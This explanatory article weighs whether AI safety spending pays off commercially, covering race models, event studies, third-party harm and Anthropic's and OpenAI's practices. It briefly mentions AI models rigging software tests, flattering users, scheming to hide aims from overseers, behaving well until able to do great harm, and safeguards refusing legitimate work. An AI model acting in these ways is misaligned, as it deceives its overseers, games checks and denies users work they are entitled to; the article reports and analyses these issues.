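# Does investment in AI safety pay off commercially?

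## What counts as safety investment, and what it means for it to pay

AI safety investment is the money, staff and computing power that a company commits, or the delays it accepts, to make its AI systems less likely to cause harm. Examples include testing a chatbot for factual errors, blocking requests for help with malware, and holding back a finished model for another month of study. People in the industry and economists disagree about whether spending more on safety leads a company to earn more.

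Whether safety investment pays off commercially affects how much outside pressure AI companies need. If safety raises profit, neglecting it is a business mistake, and governments can leave most of the correction to owners and customers. If safety lowers profit, a company will keep its promises only as long as its managers are willing and able to pay for them. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, removed the one line in its safety policy that could have stopped a release. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, published on techtrenches.dev, recounts that the company's chief science officer told Time that acting alone made little sense while competitors raced on.

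Most of the AI evidence concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The finance paper *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists five: Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling AI. DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so it has little control over how people use them.

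### Who benefits from the spending

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, sorted safety work by whether the harm comes from accidents, misuse or "structural risks". Structural risks, such as joblessness or military conflict, arise from AI's wider influence on society. For judging whether safety work pays, it is more useful to sort it by who benefits, since a company can only charge people who get something from the work.

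Some safety spending makes the product more reliable, which benefits the buyer and is hard to tell apart from spending on quality. A law firm that uses a model to summarise contracts loses money when the model invents a clause. If the developer tests for invented clauses and trains the model not to produce them, the firm gets a better tool and may pay more for it.

Safeguards against misuse are the filters, monitoring, refusals and access limits that make a released model harder to use for harm. They mostly benefit people who are not customers, such as the target of a phishing email or the person whose face someone puts into a fake sexual image. Paying customers who plan no misuse get little from them and sometimes get a worse product. In September 2026 OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop users' tasks, according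 to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic was meanwhile telling customers that its new models would intervene 85 percent less often on medical and biology questions. Fewer interventions need not mean weaker protection, because a more accurate filter also interrupts less. But Anthropic's decision to advertise the figure suggests that it expects customers to object to interruptions.

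Another kind of safety investment is research or delay aimed at catastrophic risk, such as work on keeping control of systems more capable than today's. If it succeeds, everyone benefits, including rivals who paid nothing towards it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats such research as close to a public good, which companies probably do too little of because it has large upfront costs and its results spill over to others. Safety research also competes for the same chips as serving customers and training stronger models, as Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to give this kind of safety research 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

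A single project can benefit several groups. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully helps the buyer today and may matter for controlling stronger systems later, and Gan notes that legitimate safety research can also advance capabilities. A company's total "safety budget" is therefore a poor measure of its investment in safety, because it can include a good deal of work the company would have done anyway. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) examines the more useful question of which kinds of safety research AI companies have their own reasons to pursue, and which might need support from governments or philanthropists.

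### The company's ledger

The private return on safety investment is the difference between what a company earns with the investment and what *the same company* would have earned without it. A developer may spend heavily on safety and grow quickly because its models write good code, in which case its growth is not evidence that the safety spending paid off. Comparing it with a less careful rival doesn't isolate the effect of safety spending either, because a prosperous company may have more to spend (economists call this problem endogeneity). Since nobody can observe how the company would have done without the spending, every estimate relies on a substitute for that comparison.

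In principle the calculation is short:

*private return = added revenue + (fall in the probability of an accident × the loss the company itself would bear) − cost of the work − sales lost to delay and refusals*

Strictly, both sales entries should count profit, meaning revenue minus the cost of serving those sales. Added revenue comes from customers who prefer a safer product and can recognise one. The company's own loss from an accident includes damages, fines, repairs and lost customers.

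The cost of delay is hard to estimate because it depends on how much a company gains by being first to market. Askell and colleagues assume that the first company gains at least a moderate advantage, for instance because customers find it costly to switch later. They concede that this advantage may not exist in AI, since a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, in which case delay would cost less than developers fear.

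Suppose a developer can spend $100 million on safeguards that cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 10 percent to 5 percent. Expected harm, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, falls from $1 billion to $500 million. But the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, and other people would bear the rest. The safeguards therefore save the company $50 million in expected losses, which leaves it $50 million worse off before any effect on sales. Society as a whole, including the company, is $400 million better off.

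Those two results differ because one measures the private return and the other measures the social return. The company would break even if courts or regulators made it bear 20 percent of the harm instead of 10, or if customers rewarded the safeguards with an extra $50 million of profit. A month's delay that cost it $30 million in profit would increase the loss to $80 million.

Lost sales count differently for a company and for society. When a customer leaves a cautious developer for a rival, the developer loses the whole sale, but society loses little if the rival does the job as well and as safely. When a refusal stops useful work that no one else then does, society loses the benefit of that work too. A company can therefore earn a good private return on safety work that mainly wins customers from competitors, but a poor one on work that protects millions of strangers.

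None of this requires managers to care only about profit. Askell and colleagues call the purely profit-driven company a kind of worst case and do not find it plausible. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public. It is unclear how much profit the company would give up under that duty. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would value the shares lower because of it, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thought the company was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. A company with such aims can accept a negative private return on safety investment,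 but it still has to fund that investment.

### Third-party harm

The result in the invented case depended on the nine-tenths of the harm that fell on others. Third-party harm is harm to people who are neither customers nor owners of the company, and economists call it a negative externality. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Faulty brakes also endanger pedestrians, who didn't buy the car and so can't respond as its driver can, by refusing to buy that make again.

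Lawsuits, fines and public anger can make a company bear part of the harm it causes. They work badly when harm is spread thinly over many people, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that companies have less reason to invest in preventing harm in these cases. The first edition (2025) compared many potential AI harms to pollution and tobacco, but acknowledged that empirical evidence of underinvestment was scarce. Much of the case that companies underinvest rests on economic theory. For example, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a formal model to show that a developer selling to other businesses may underinvest because it does not capture the full value of its safety work.

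Filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission give some evidence of which harms companies treat as their own problem, because registered companies must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings that the companies involved made before and after, using language models to sort both into 24 types of risk. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose the relevant type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing.

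Filings covered the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, in which the AI made errors, broke down or came under attack, compared with 2 percent of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Two incidents in November 2024 at Google's parent company, Alphabet, show the contrast. Alphabet's filings had already described the type of risk involved when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. They had not described the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent.

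A missing disclosure does not prove that the company paid nothing. Allmendinger and colleagues studied filings, not costs, and their sample left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not yet filing. Still, the same gap appeared within Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, so differences in candor between companies cannot fully explain it. The gap can also narrow over time. For discrimination and toxic content that harmed groups or society at large, filings omitted the risk in 85 percent of incidents before 2024 and in 3 percent afterwards. The data cannot show whether new laws or the arrival of ChatGPT caused the change.

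A company cannot lose more than it has, which limits how much of a catastrophe's damage it can be made to pay for. If a developer worth $50 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, it would bear at most 5 percent, however strict the law. Insurance can raise that limit only so far. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reported that Anthropic told prospective investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. When a loss would strike the whole economy, each investor may also allow for the danger while treating its probability as outside their control. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, makes this assumption in a model of AI investment.

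### How an event study measures the company's loss

Researchers often use share prices to estimate what an accident cost a company, because accounts are slow to show the effect and profit changes for many reasons at once. An event study estimates the value of a piece of news from how far the share price moved beyond what the overall market explains. The method assumes that investors respond to news quickly and sensibly, so that a price change over a day or two reflects the profit they now expect the company to gain or lose.

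*Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) sets out the usual procedure. The researcher picks an event window, often the day of the announcement and the day after, then uses an earlier stretch of trading, say 120 days, to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return this relation predicts.

Suppose a company is worth $200 billion and its share price normally moves 1.2 percent for every 1 percent move in the market. On the day it reports a serious accident, the market falls 1 percent, so its shares would normally fall 1.2 percent. They fall 4.2 percent. The abnormal return is minus 3 percent, and the estimated cost of the news to shareholders is $6 billion.

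That figure could be noise. If the share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2 percent on days without news, it will move by 3 percent or more, up or down, on roughly one such day in eight. MacKinlay warns that tests on a single event are unlikely to be useful. Averaging over many events reduces the noise. With 25 unrelated accidents, the standard error drops from 2 percent to 0.4 percent, and an average fall of 3 percent would be easy to distinguish from chance.

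MacKinlay's example uses 600 earnings announcements by 30 large American companies. Shares rose by an abnormal 0.97 percent on the day of good news and fell by an abnormal 0.68 percent on the day of bad news, and both moves were far larger than chance would explain. But the good-news shares had already gained about 1 percent over the preceding twenty days. Investors had anticipated part of the news, so a study of the announcement day alone would have missed about half of the effect.

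An event study also measures only an event's effect on the company's shareholders. If an accident does $10 billion of damage to people outside the company and investors expect the company to pay none of it, the abnormal return will be near zero.

Event studies are hard to apply to frontier AI companies. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares before its 2026 offering, and OpenAI was still in the early stages of preparing one that September. Alphabet's shares have traded for years, but a single AI incident is tiny relative to its revenue. Researchers can sometimes look at other companies' shares instead. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* compares the returns of shares that are highly sensitive to AI with those of shares that are not, in narrow windows around model releases. The gap in returns widened around the releases, but an important part of it built up gradually in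 other weeks, which had no announcement for an event study to use.

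## The view that safety pays

The idea that a company can profit by treating people better than the law requires is older than the AI industry. In *Strategic Management* (1984), the business scholar R. Edward Freeman told managers to attend to all of a company's stakeholders, meaning anyone who can affect its success or is affected by its actions. Thomas Jones built on that advice in *Instrumental Stakeholder Theory* (1995) by predicting that good conduct would help a company succeed commercially, which is what "instrumental" refers to.

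Jones reasoned that a supplier that expects a customer to cheat spends money on lawyers and inspections, and that an employee who expects the same from an employer holds back effort. A company that its partners trust avoids much of this expense and lost effort, so Jones predicted that it would outcompete a company that takes every short-term advantage. He also argued, drawing on the economist Robert Frank, that trustworthiness is hard to fake for long. If so, the profit goes mainly to companies whose managers are actually trustworthy.

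In *Strategy and Society* (2006), Porter and Kramer criticised companies for scattering money across good causes and advised them to pick social problems that overlap with their own business. One of their examples was Toyota's Prius, a hybrid car that cut emissions and gave Toyota a lead over other carmakers. By their reasoning, an AI company should expect a commercial return on some of its safety work and little on the rest.

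### How safety could earn an AI company money

The most direct way for safety work to pay off is by attracting customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) that the company had found "synergies" between its safety research and building models that businesses want. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said. A bank that lets a model handle customer accounts needs it to follow instructions, protect confidential information and resist manipulation by outsiders, and safety researchers work on all of these problems. Amodei added that selling to businesses gives a developer better incentives than selling advertising, because a company that makes money from its users' attention profits from making its product addictive. Customers also had other reasons to choose Claude, above all its strength at writing code.

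Safety can also save money by preventing accidents, and even a minor failure can be expensive. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, apparently because officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic considered the weakness minor, but it had to switch off both models for every customer to comply, according to a company statement quoted in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026). Stronger safeguards might have kept the models on sale, although Anthropic says some narrow bypasses are inevitable.

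A record of caution might also earn a company goodwill from regulators, who may give it the benefit of the doubt. Rules modelled on its existing practices will cost it less than they cost its rivals. In 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking this advantage through "regulatory capture", meaning that it exaggerated threats to win rules that it was best placed to meet. But any goodwill depends on who is in office. Kahn also found that Anthropic's positions on safety and regulation had alienated much of the administration.

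Finally, investing in safety could pay off through recruitment. Researchers who worry about AI may prefer a careful employer, stay longer and perhaps accept less pay. A few people can determine how quickly a company's models improve, so even a modest hiring advantage could be worth a great deal.

### Alignment as product quality

Alignment is the work of getting a model to do what its developers and users intend. People who think safety pays often argue that a better-aligned model is a better product. Their classic example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022.

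GPT-3 had learned to continue text. If a user asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with a list of similar requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) retrained GPT-3 in three steps. First, paid labellers wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers. Labellers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they adjusted the first model so that the second would score its answers higher. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

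Labellers preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the labellers preferred the retrained one about 85 percent of the time. The extra training used less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Most of the prompts came from people using OpenAI's models, so the labellers were judging the kind of work users wanted done. Nobody measured what users would pay for the improvement.

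The retraining lowered the model's scores on some standard tests, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of it by mixing some of the original training into the retraining. Later in 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* that small models scored lower after retraining, while larger ones improved on almost all of the tests.

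Other results count against the view that alignment and quality are the same thing. When Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT to write something toxic, its text was more toxic than GPT-3's because it was better at following instructions. A developer that wants to stop malicious users therefore has to pay for separate safeguards. Training on people's preferences can also teach a model to flatter. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with their mistaken belief over a correct one.

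Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) distinguishes "alignment capabilities" from "alignment science" in the company's research. Alignment capabilities are methods for training better-behaved models, such as RLHF, and they often have economic value. Alignment science checks whether a model really is aligned and whether today's methods will still work on more capable systems. It includes interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Anthropic acknowledged a long-running debate over whether RLHF, which makes money, was "really" safety research. It argued that RLHF did count, because later safety methods built on it. It also hoped that showing alignment to be useful would give other developers a reason to invest in it.

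Contributors to online forums disagree about how much safety work companies have a commercial incentive to do. Some think poor alignment is the main obstacle to selling AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. An agent that leaks personal data, or rigs a software test so that faulty code passes, is little use to a business. On this view, companies also have a commercial reason to prevent scheming, in which a model conceals its aims from the people in charge of it. Others reply that interpretability and research on scheming bring in little revenue, and that a company would earn more by spending the money on a cheaper or more capable model.

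The case for this view depends heavily on whether the failures that customers notice have the same causes as those that could lead to a catastrophe. Users will soon complain about a coding agent that rigs tests. But a model that behaved well until it had the opportunity to do great harm would satisfy its users until then, so the developer would receive no complaints to warn it of the problem or give it a reason to look. A few contributors also worry that if alignment makes powerful systems easier to sell, companies may use each improvement to move faster, so that the work earns them a return without reducing the overall risk.

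### The race to the top

Anthropic extends the argument from one company to the whole industry. The statement of values in its *Making AI systems you can rely on* urges staff to "ignite a race to the top on safety", in which developers must compete to build the safest systems. It calls building trustworthy systems a collective responsibility and adds, "and the market agrees". In November 2026 a spokesperson told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that Anthropic wanted to prove that a careful developer can also do well in business, and to get AI companies to compete on safety.

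On this view, a careful company first needs one of the best models, because few customers or rivals will notice it if its product is weak. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, as calling this "a calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. The argument is that the careful company then wins business and researchers, and rivals adopt its practices to avoid losing more of either.

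The spokesperson's two aims need different evidence. To show that a careful company can succeed, Anthropic only has to earn enough to cover the cost of its caution, and revenue from an excellent coding model could be enough. Rivals will feel pressure to copy its safety practices only if those practices are winning it customers or staff.

If every developer matched Anthropic's safeguards, Anthropic could no longer use them to stand out. An ordinary company would regard that as a loss, but Anthropic counts it as a success because its stated purpose covers the effects of AI in general. A race to the top could therefore benefit society most once safety no longer gives the leader a commercial advantage.

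The usual evidence that rivals do copy is the spread of safety frameworks, but governments were pressing for these policies at the same time. A framework says how a developer will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds any. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and 15 other companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Meta's came out a week before the Paris summit, 17 months after Anthropic's, so the Seoul promise explains its timing better than competition for customers does.

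### Recruitment and retention

Concern about safety helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. Former employees told Nolan that the company's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, although some also mentioned personal conflicts. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community.

The figures for later years appear to favor Anthropic. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 stayed at least two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64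 percent at Meta.

Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is too small to mean much. Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023, so two percentage points amount to fewer than four people. SignalFire attributed part of the movement between companies to Anthropic being "the hot new startup" and to DeepMind having a larger, longer-serving staff who were ready for a change.

Growth also distorts the ratio of hires to departures. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3, according to figures from the data company Zeki in Fortune (2026). DeepMind's ratio had fallen to about 2 by the third quarter of 2026. Suppose two companies with 1,000 staff each lose 50 people in a year. One doubles its staff, which takes 1,050 hires, and the other grows by 5 percent, which takes 100. Their ratios are 21 to 1 and 2 to 1, even though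 their employees are equally likely to leave. Anthropic grew from fewer than 200 people in late 2023 to about 2,300 two years later, so its high ratio is weak evidence of why people joined or stayed.

Evidence that people accept less money to work at Anthropic would be more persuasive. OODA Loop reported that when Meta was making enormous offers to AI researchers in 2025, Amodei refused to match them and said his employees were staying anyway. But employees with shares had a financial reason to stay. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in late 2025, and it was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading in November 2026. By the summer of 2026, Amodei was warning staff that more people were joining for the money rather than the mission, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese news report. Star researchers were also choosing other companies.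 In one week that June, Google lost John Jumper to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead its Gemini models, to OpenAI, according to Southern's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026).

A company known for safety can also lose people who stop believing in that reputation. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

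### Belief in safety as a business advantage

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, thinks Anthropic profits from its staff's *belief* in their safety mission. Like any developer, Anthropic has commercial reasons to hinder competitors, collect customers' data and deal directly with the people who use its models. At another company, such moves might set idealistic researchers against management. Thompson argues that Anthropic's researchers accept them because they sincerely believe that only they take the danger of AI seriously enough, and so see each move as a safety measure.

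Thompson's main example is the launch of Fable in June 2026. Anthropic announced that it would quietly make the model less useful to anyone developing a rival frontier model, which it estimated would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. It said it wanted to avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. Anthropic later dropped the secrecy and said it would openly pass such requests to an older model. It also began keeping all Fable users' data for 30 days to catch attempts to get around the safeguards. Thompson could imagine Anthropic one day training on that data in the name of safety. In an earlier note, quoted in Reece (2026), he wrote that employees saw a regrettable but necessary precaution where he saw a hard-nosed decision to cut off competitors.

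Thompson credits Anthropic with "perfect alignment between talent and mission and business". OpenAI went through years of internal conflict after ChatGPT turned it from a research laboratory into a consumer business, and it lost many people to Anthropic. He compares Anthropic to Apple, which has always presented its self-serving decisions as good for its users, as they often were. He also fears this match between mission and business, because people convinced of their own good intentions can justify almost anything, and Anthropic is building something far more powerful than a phone.

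If Thompson is right, Anthropic profits from its employees' convictions about safety. This weakens the case for investing in safety, because the company could profit about as much from measures that prevented no harm. Jones's point about sincerity partly answers this objection, since employees see how decisions are made and might stop believing in a company that never gave anything up for safety. But Thompson infers employees' views mostly from the company's public statements and conduct, and offers no direct evidence of them.

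More cynical observers regard the warnings as marketing, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is powerful. Thompson has some sympathy with this view. In April 2026 Anthropic declared Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public, and two months later it released Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Still, he found Fable's abilities impressive and was willing to believe that the cautious release had been justified.

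Anthropic's early conduct is hard to explain as marketing. By its own account, it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and took the lead in the consumer market. Anthropic's prospectus also fits poorly with the view that its warnings are marketing, because a company that sold itself with alarming warnings might be expected to use them on investors. Mowshowitz found that the document mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". But the same warning might attract customers who want a powerful tool and frighten investors who would have to bear the losses.

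## The view that competition punishes safety

The economist Milton Friedman argued in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) that a corporate executive is an employee of the company's owners, who usually want as much profit as they can make within the law and ordinary ethical custom. In his view, an executive who spends more on cutting pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies is therefore spending the money of shareholders, customers or employees without their agreement.

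Friedman also doubted that such an executive could keep it up. Shareholders might dismiss him, and customers and employees could leave for "less scrupulous" companies. Suppose two AI developers sell equally good models for $10 per million words, which cost $8 to produce. One of them spends another $1 on safeguards that its customers don't value. Its rival can cut its price to $8.90 and still profit, but the careful developer would lose money at that price.

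Friedman acknowledged that some spending that looks generous is really self-interest. A large employer in a small town, for example, may pay for local amenities because they help it recruit. By the same reasoning, he would not have objected to safety work that customers pay for. His objection applies to the rest, which mostly protects strangers. He also accepted that owners may want something other than profit. People who knowingly buy shares in a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic have little reason to complain when it spends money on its stated purpose, but their consent does not stop a cheaper rival from taking its customers.

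### A race to build the first powerful AI

Safety work can also slow a company down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c − s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

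Only the winner's precautions matter. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and *1 − e* to each loser, where *e* stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own. In the simplest version of their model, teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. All *n* teams choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

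Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*, and winning is worth *s × e* more to it than losing. But in the races it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε/n* on average. The gain and the cost balance when

*s = μ / (e × n)*

If *μ* divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity, *e*, is at least 1, the teams choose complete safety. When *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams will be completely safe, but five will each choose a safety level of 0.4, which makes the probability of disaster 60 percent. A team that seldom wins has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. Halving the enmity between the five teams cuts the probability of disaster to 20 percent, because losing seems less bad.

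Information can make the race more dangerous. With the same values of *μ* and *e*, the probability of disaster is:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If every team's capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead.

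When capability matters little and enmity is low, however, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because only weak teams gamble and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

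The model leaves out most of what happens in a market, including customers, courts and regulators. It covers a single race in which teams choose their precautions only once. It assumes that safety always slows a team down, which is wrong for the kind of alignment work that made InstructGPT a better product. But it also assumes that the winner loses its entire prize if there is a disaster. A company that could keep most of its profit while other people suffered the harm would have less reason to be careful than these teams do.

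### A game with two companies

Competition can also discourage safety in a more ordinary market, with no single prize for the winner. Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for $200 million of sales. Safety work costs $30 million. If both do it, or neither does, they split the sales evenly. If only one skips it, that company releases its model sooner and takes $150 million of the sales. A company that skips the work also expects to lose $50 million through accidents. Their profits, in millions of dollars, are:

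| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 70, B 70 | A 20, B 100 |
| **A cuts safety** | A 100, B 20 | A 50, B 50 |

Whatever B does, A earns $30 million more by cutting safety, and B is in the same position. So both cut safety and earn $50 million each, although they would have earned $70 million each if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on how much of the accident cost the companies bear. Cutting safety saves a company $30 million and wins it $50 million of sales, so it pays as long as the company's own expected accident loss is below $80 million. If the total expected harm is $250 million, each careless company currently bears a fifth of the harm it causes. If courts made each company bear more than 32 percent, both would do better to be careful, whatever the other did. Customers could have the same effect by moving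 more than $30 million of sales from a careless company to a careful one.

If the expected accident loss were below $30 million, the companies would not want even a rule that bound them both, because each would earn more when both were careless than when both were careful, regardless of the harm to other people. Companies therefore share an interest in safety rules only if they bear enough of the harm themselves.

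The loss from unsafe development may also come later than the gain. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in every round, and the one that makes more progress wins a prize. Unsafe development has a higher payoff in each round, whatever the rival does, but it adds to a risk that the company faces later. A manager who considered the whole race might therefore choose safe development.

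### The evidence for a race

Bengio and colleagues count competition among the market failures that make AI risks hard to manage. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one, and governments that see AI as strategically important may face a similar choice. They say only that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk "may" be at a disadvantage. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well these work in the long run.

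The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and argued instead from the market's cost structure and from other industries. Training a leading model costs far more than serving another user. GPT-4, for example, cost an estimated $40 million to train, and answering a query was thought to cost a few cents. A company that gets ahead can therefore serve much of the market, so companies have a reason to skimp on testing if doing so would put them ahead.

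The 2025 edition compared AI developers to early airlines, some of which cut corners on safety to keep fares low when profits were thin. But it also noted that a risky release could damage users' trust, so in the long run companies might have a stronger reason to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests.

Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, which let OpenAI take the lead among consumers but did not keep Anthropic out of the market. The case gives a rough idea of what delay can cost, although nobody knows how much more Anthropic might have earned by releasing first. When Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February 2026, it cited its rivals. This suggests that its managers felt competitive pressure, but competition would also be a convenient excuse for dropping a costly promise.

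*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a race between AI developers could raise the risk of catastrophe. It models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power each could use to make its models more capable would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. Requiring every developer to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without slowing the race, would reduce the chance only to about 54 percent.

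These figures aren't evidence that real developers are racing. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of competition so that the model's developers would choose to go that fast. Customers in the model also don't reward developers for being careful. The model does suggest that slowing down could reduce the danger more than extra spending on safety would.

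### Whether companies can cooperate

Askell and colleagues accept that competition can reduce investment in safety, but regard this as a problem companies can solve together. They ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't all race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make those companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

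They argue that a company is more likely to be careful when:

- it trusts its rivals to be careful too;
- it gains more from everyone being careful;
- it loses less if a rival breaks its word;
- it gains less from breaking its own;
- it loses more if everyone is careless.

Trust alone would not help in the game above, because a company earns $30 million more by cutting safety even when its rival is certain to be careful. Suppose courts charged a company an extra $40 million for being less careful than its rival. Cutting safety while the rival was careful would then earn it $60 million, less than the $70 million it could earn by being careful too. But if the rival cut safety, the company would still earn more by doing the same. It would therefore be careful only if it was more than 75 percent sure that its rival would be. If some arrangement also gave a careful company $20 million whenever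 its rival cut safety, that threshold would fall to 50 percent.

Companies can build trust by letting others check what they do. Greater transparency was one of the four strategies in OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of work by Askell and colleagues. They point to the American nuclear industry, whose own organisation inspects power plants and shares good practice. This programme has a better reputation than a similar one in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties. Monitoring also needs a clear standard, because companies that disagree about what they promised can't easily tell when one of them has broken a promise.

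Cooperation is easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, since each can respond if another cheats. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and if the leading company's AI gets too far ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. They race when this risk is low, and may either race or hold back when it is moderate. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they can hold back without any government telling them to.

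In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually increased the danger, but the teams in their model each made one choice and could not respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh's result also depends on the assumption that a disaster would destroy the companies' own profits.

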